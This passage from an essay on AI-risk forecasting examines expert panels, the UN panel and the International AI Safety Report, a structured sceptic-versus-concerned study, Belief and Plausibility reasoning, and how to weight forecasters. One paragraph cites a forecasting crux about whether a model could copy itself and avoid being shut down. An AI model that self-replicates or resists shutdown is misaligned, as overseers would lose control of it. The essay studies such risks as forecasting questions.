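The faster, scientist-led report also continued, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Its writing team of over 30 people has full discretion over its content. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gives technical feedback, which the writers use "where appropriate". The nominees can therefore advise but not decide, which is a neat way to separate membership from weight. Narayanan is one of the report's senior advisers and Kapoor is one of its writers, so the team includes prominent critics of extinction forecasts. Bengio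 and colleagues also narrowed the report's scope to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN panel.

There are now two scientist-led bodies, and nobody is running the slow process in which governments negotiate the text. This has helped speed, but the claim that governments accept findings more readily if they help to write them remains untested. The United States voted against the UN panel and is also absent from the safety report's list of nominating countries.

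The two bodies also share people. Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two of the report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, sit on the UN panel. Pouget and colleagues expected some overlap and thought it would help. It probably helps with coordination, but it also makes agreement between the two reports weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups.

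When a broad body has to agree on a text, the wording can also leave out important points. The UN panel's mandate is to record both consensus and disagreement, and the United Nations describes its preliminary report as a "broad consensus" that doesn't require any member to endorse every point. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel's agreed definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that this apparent neutrality is itself political. A forecasting panel has an easier task, since its members can each give a number without agreeing on wording. An inclusive body could choose the questions and define the outcomes, and a separate panel could forecast them.

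### Opponents who look for a test

The Forecasting Research Institute tried another approach in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism.

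For eight weeks, participants read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their views about 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these small changes had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

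One of the best cruxes was whether an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments, said a demonstration would worry them, and the concerned participants said that years without one would reassure them. Either result would therefore bring the groups closer, but the expected change was small. The gap between a typical pair would narrow from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5.

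The institute considered several explanations for the dispute. Misunderstanding was an unlikely cause, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Short-term forecasts explained little of the dispute. Both groups also thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned.

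They disagreed about what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The forecasts differed because the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the example of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

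There is little evidence so far that the project improves accuracy, because most of its questions don't resolve until 2030. The evidence that it improves legitimacy is more convincing, because each side can find its own case in the report, stated by people who hold it. The two sides may also be able to agree on policy while their forecasts still differ. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

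The institute picked people because they disagreed, so the equal numbers don't show how common either view is. Few organisers can get so many hours from each member. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a less time-consuming version, in which specialists make estimates alone and then discuss them with superforecasters who question their reasons.

The sceptics were open to demonstrations, and the UN panel described the Hugging Face breach as an event in a real system, not a laboratory. The institute could also run an inexpensive follow-up by asking the same 22 people whether the breach changed their minds.

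### Advice without a single probability

Some disagreement about probabilities may come from asking for a probability at all. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests reporting two other quantities from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it, and the gap between the two is ignorance.

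In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two sides are definitely blank. If someone insists on a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen, but that hides how much you don't know.

This can change what a dispute seems to be about. At the start of the 2023 project, the concerned group's probability was 250 times the sceptical group's. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in a catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics might have strong evidence against a catastrophe, making its Plausibility about 50%, while the concerned group has almost no such evidence, making it 99.85%. The groups would then disagree about how much reason we have to feel safe. But nobody asked them for these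 figures, and what they wrote suggests that they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe.

Combining members' answers is harder. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and works out the result under different assumptions:

| What the rest of each expert's certainty means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
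| Evidence against a catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Dempster's rule discards the conflict between the experts and rescales what is left, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. An organiser who chose the rule after seeing the answers could therefore produce almost any headline result. Lohn admits that the variety of rules is an important shortcoming, and that Belief may be no easier to estimate accurately than probability.

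The method also leaves a decision open more often. The ministry should spend $10 million to prevent a $100 million loss if the probability is above 10%, but with a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%, a minister can defend either choice. If preparation costs only $2 million, the threshold is 2%, and preparing makes sense across the whole range. If it costs $40 million, the threshold is 40%, and preparing doesn't make sense anywhere in the range. The ministry can therefore use the two figures to find decisions that don't depend on settling the experts' dispute. For other decisions, the minister has to make a political choice about how cautious to be about what nobody knows, and should make it openly.

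Belief and Plausibility have a serious drawback for accuracy, because a Brier score needs a single probability. Lohn recommends only that officials keep asking for the probability and also ask how strong the evidence is on each side, which still lets the organiser score the forecasts.

### A candidate with no record

Suppose a panel of nine forecasters, whose dates for a milestone average 2032, is considering a candidate who says 2052. The candidate would widen the spread of dates but has never made a scored forecast. The organiser would act differently under each design.

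| Design | What the organiser does | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Earned weights | Gives the candidate the same seed questions as the others | 2032 with no weight, 2034 with average weight, 2037 with three times the others' weight |
| Separate reporting | Publishes the candidate's forecast beside the nine's | 2032 and 2052 |
| SSHAC | Tests the argument for 2052 and weights it if it is defensible | 2036 if the argument gets 20% |
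| Two bodies | Lets an inclusive body question the forecast but not change it | 2032, unless the panel is persuaded |
| Structured disagreement | Pairs the candidate with an optimist to look for an early test | None |
| Belief and Plausibility | Asks how strong the evidence is for and against arrival by, say, 2040 | A range for that year |

Earned weights deal best with a missing track record, because seed questions can create one in an afternoon. But they are a poor guide to whether this particular forecast is right, since someone can know the past well and still be wrong about 2052. SSHAC's procedure examines the forecast itself and doesn't need a track record. Lohn's questions might show that the candidate has no particular evidence for a late date and chose 2052 to express uncertainty. In that case, the panel should widen its range and leave its central forecast roughly where it is.

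An organiser could combine these by admitting the candidate on probation. The panel would publish the candidate's forecast and reasons at once, but leave the forecast out of the headline number until enough questions had resolved to set a weight. On LEAP, ordinary questions about benchmarks and electricity could serve as the seed questions. Probation works less well for extinction or other distant outcomes, because accuracy on short-run questions may not carry over to them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes calibrating experts against known outcomes as a key unresolved problem in estimating AI risk.

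None of the designs will satisfy a member who objects to a low weight. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that it is natural for someone accepted onto a panel to expect an equal share. Cooke says that experts with no weight are not "rejected", because a smaller group already captures their input. That may be true of the fifth economist with the same opinion, but the nine forecasters don't capture the view of someone who says 2052.

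*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) kept the experts' weights anonymous, which spares people embarrassment. On an international panel, anonymity would also prevent the public from learning whether the only African member had any influence. It is misleading to advertise a panel's members from 37 countries if its forecast depends on three of them. Announcing the weighting rule before anyone joins is fairer, although some of the most sought-after experts may then decline.

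Whoever chooses the seed questions also strongly influences the weights. Questions about test scores will tend to favour computer scientists, and questions about wages will tend to favour economists. Letting an inclusive body choose the questions would be more legitimate, but its members could favour subjects on which their own candidates do well. The organiser could draw the questions at random from a list that both sides had approved, which would at least make it hard for either side to rig the weights.
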